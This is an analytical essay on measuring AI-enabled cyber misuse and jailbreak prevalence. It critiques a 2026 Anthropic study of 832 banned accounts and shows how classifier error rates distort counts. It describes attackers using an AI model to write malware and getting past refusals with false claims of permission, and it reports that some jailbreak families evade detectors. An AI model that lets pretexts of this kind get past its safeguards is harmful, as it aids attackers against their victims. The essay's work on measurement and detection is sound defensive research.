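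Guru and colleagues summarized each account's activity and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. An observation is probably one technique used by one account, rather than a single request, because accounts averaged 16.7 observations and the median account used 16 different techniques. The total therefore does not measure how often these people asked Claude for help.

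The most quotable result in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is that 67.3% of the accounts studied (560 of 832) used AI to develop malware. Anthropic had banned all 832 accounts for hacking and selected them because it understood their activities best. Readers who see only the percentage could easily think it applies to everyone Anthropic bans. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* avoided this mistake by quoting Anthropic's statement that the 832 were "just a subset" of the banned accounts.

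If Anthropic had banned 100,000 accounts that year for all reasons, including spam and fraud, the 560 would be 0.56% of them. The true share of malware developers could be higher, because some accounts outside the study might also have been used to write malware. Calculating it would require the total number of bans and information about those other accounts.

The selection may also affect other results, such as Guru and colleagues' finding that 80% of the users had misused Claude Code. A coding agent leaves a detailed record of the commands it ran, which makes it easier to work out what the user was doing. Someone who asked a few questions in an ordinary chat may have left too little evidence to be included in the study.

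### The rise in risk scores

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). The score is the sum of three components: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or potential impact.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components, so one zero makes the whole score zero. Suppose each component is scored out of 10, and a user with clear criminal intent scores 9 for threat, 8 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact because no victim is known. Multiplying gives 0, but adding gives 17 out of 30. Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts deserve attention, but a high score then does not show that an attack succeeded, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge.

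The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The researchers see this as evidence that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they accept that better detection may have contributed. If the mix of attackers had stayed the same, and Anthropic had at first been equally likely to include risky and less risky accounts, it would have had to become about two and a half times as likely to include a risky account as a less risky one to produce this rise. That would be a large change, so risk probably did increase somewhat, unless the scoring also changed.

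Account discovery, in which an attacker looks for valid accounts inside a network, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. This is consistent with attackers using Claude more after breaking in. But the data come from the same selected accounts, so the shift could also reflect a change in what Anthropic was detecting.

Guru and colleagues also say that a growing number of people use AI for cyber operations, but the percentages cannot show this growth. If 600 of the accounts had come from the first half of the year and 232 from the second, the number with at least a medium score would have fallen from about 201 to 130 even as their share rose. The researchers do not report how many accounts came from each half.

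### How a good classifier can give a bad estimate

A developer can't reliably measure prevalence by running a classifier on all its conversations and counting those it flags if jailbreaks are rare. Suppose a company has 1 billion conversations in a month, and 1 in 100,000 is a jailbreak. Its classifier catches 90% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. It would flag 9,000 jailbreaks and about 1 million other conversations, so the count would be about 100 times the true number of jailbreaks.

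| | Jailbreaks | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 999,990 | 1,008,990 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 998,990,010 | 998,991,010 |
| Total | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 1,009,000 conversations, of which 9,000, or 0.9%, are jailbreaks. A company that used these flags to report a million jailbreaks would overstate the number by a factor of about 100. On a website where 1% of conversations were jailbreaks, about 90% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. A classifier that works well on a research collection may therefore be almost useless for measuring prevalence on a commercial product.

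If the company knows both error rates, it can correct for them. Let p be the true share of jailbreaks, q the share of conversations flagged, s the share of jailbreaks that the classifier catches, and f the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags. The flagged share is:

q = sp + f(1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the corrected estimate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, q is 0.100899%, so p is (0.00100899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, which is correct.

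The correction fails if the company is even slightly wrong about f. Suppose it still believes that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations, but the true rate is 0.09%. The classifier then flags 908,991 conversations, and the formula gives (0.000908991 − 0.001) / 0.899, or about −0.0001. That is an estimate of minus 101,000 jailbreaks, which is impossible. If the true rate is 0.11%, the estimate is about 121,000, or 12 times the real number.

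To estimate the number of jailbreaks to within 50%, the company would need to know f to within about 0.00045 percentage points. Measuring it that precisely would take a random sample of about 190 million conversations known to be harmless, which is too many to check by hand.

Error rates measured in a laboratory are also unreliable for live traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak inside a model. Each detector was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated dataset, then tried on prompts from real users. One detector wrongly flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these, depending on the model. If a company's false-flag rate changed in the same proportion, the 0.1% in the example would become 0.23% to 0.54%, and the company would wrongly flag millions of harmless conversations.

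The share of jailbreaks that a detector catches also depends on which kinds people use. With Llama 3, the same detector caught 96% of one family of jailbreaks and 0.2% of another, even after Tehabsim and colleagues adjusted it for real users' prompts. So to know s, a company would have to know how common each kind of jailbreak was, which is part of what it is trying to find out. A commercial classifier may be more accurate than these detectors, which ran on small downloadable models, but its accuracy would still depend on the mix of attacks.

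That mix changes over time. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from 2023, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own labels kept that share at about 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. These rates are very good for blocking jailbreaks, but the same 0.1% false-flag rate produced nearly a million errors in the example.

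For the same reason, a published flag rate does not measure prevalence. Cunningham and colleagues reported that Anthropic's newest weapons classifier refused 0.05% of real requests in tests. That figure is a value for q. Estimating the rate of prohibited requests from it would require the false-flag rate on the same traffic, and estimating the rate of jailbreaks would also require knowing how many users had tried to disguise their requests.

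### Counting false reasons as jailbreaks

The count of jailbreaks also depends on whether it includes pretexts, which were common in the logs that Cisco Talos studied. Brodt and colleagues' definition includes a lie that overcomes a refusal, but Anthropic's narrower one may not. KELA calls this kind of deception "vibe hacking", according to Digital IT News, which describes it as disguising malicious tasks as legitimate requests.

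Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the billion conversations, or 1 million, include a claim of permission or a professional reason that gets the model to answer. If 5% of those claims are lies, they add 50,000 successful pretexts to the 10,000 jailbreaks in the original example, which makes the total six times as large. If 1% are lies, the total doubles, and if 20% are lies, it is 21 times as large.

The conversations could be identical in all three cases, so a better classifier would not show which is right. A toxicity filter would probably miss nearly all the pretexts, because a polite request to test a server contains nothing toxic. Counting every claim of permission as a jailbreak would wrongly include 950,000 honest users if only 5% were lying.

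### What a credible estimate would need

To measure how common jailbreaking is, a developer would first have to decide what to count. It could estimate attempts, successes and pretexts separately. It would also have to choose between counting conversations and counting users. A person who tries the same jailbreak in 100 new conversations adds 100 attempts but only one user, and a person with several accounts may look like several users. The sample would have to include coding agents and the API as well as the public chatbot.

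People would then have to read some of the conversations. In the example, reviewers could check a random 10,000 of the 1,009,000 flagged conversations and would expect to find about 89 jailbreaks. This would give an estimate of roughly 9,000 jailbreaks among all flagged conversations, with a 95% margin of error of about 1,900. Unlike the correction formula, this method does not require assuming a false-flag rate, but the reviewers would still have to judge each conversation correctly.

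The jailbreaks that the classifier missed are harder to count. In the example, only about one in a million unflagged conversations is a jailbreak, so a random sample would probably contain none. The company could test the classifier on known jailbreaks, but that would not show how well it catches unfamiliar ones.

A second detector that works differently would help estimate the total number of jailbreaks, including those the first one misses. Suppose reviewers confirm 9,000 jailbreaks found by the first detector and 8,000 found by the second, with 7,200 found by both. The second detector has then found 80% of the first one's jailbreaks. If it also found 80% of all jailbreaks, the total is 8,000 / 0.8, or 10,000. This assumes that the detectors miss jailbreaks independently. But a jailbreak that looks like an ordinary request is likely to get past both, which would make the estimate too low.

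Toxic messages in WildChat provide a rough illustration. One filter flagged 8.12% of user messages, another flagged 6.05%, and both flagged the same 3.73%. The same method estimates that about 13.2% of messages were toxic, compared with the 10.5% that at least one filter flagged. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one filter had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each filter missed some.

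To identify pretexts, the company would need evidence from outside the conversation. It could ask a random sample of users who had claimed to be working on a bug bounty for proof, or check their claims with the organisation running the scheme. Some honest users would not reply and some liars would send false documents, so the result would be a range. The lower end would count only the claims shown to be false, and the upper end would also include those the company could not verify.

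To measure a trend, Anthropic would have to use the same method in both halves of its study. It could apply its current detection and risk scoring to conversations it has kept from the first half. If it then found many more risky accounts in that half, better detection would explain part of the rise from 33.5% to 56.1%. Anthropic could publish this comparison, along with the total number of active and banned accounts in each half, without revealing anyone's conversations.
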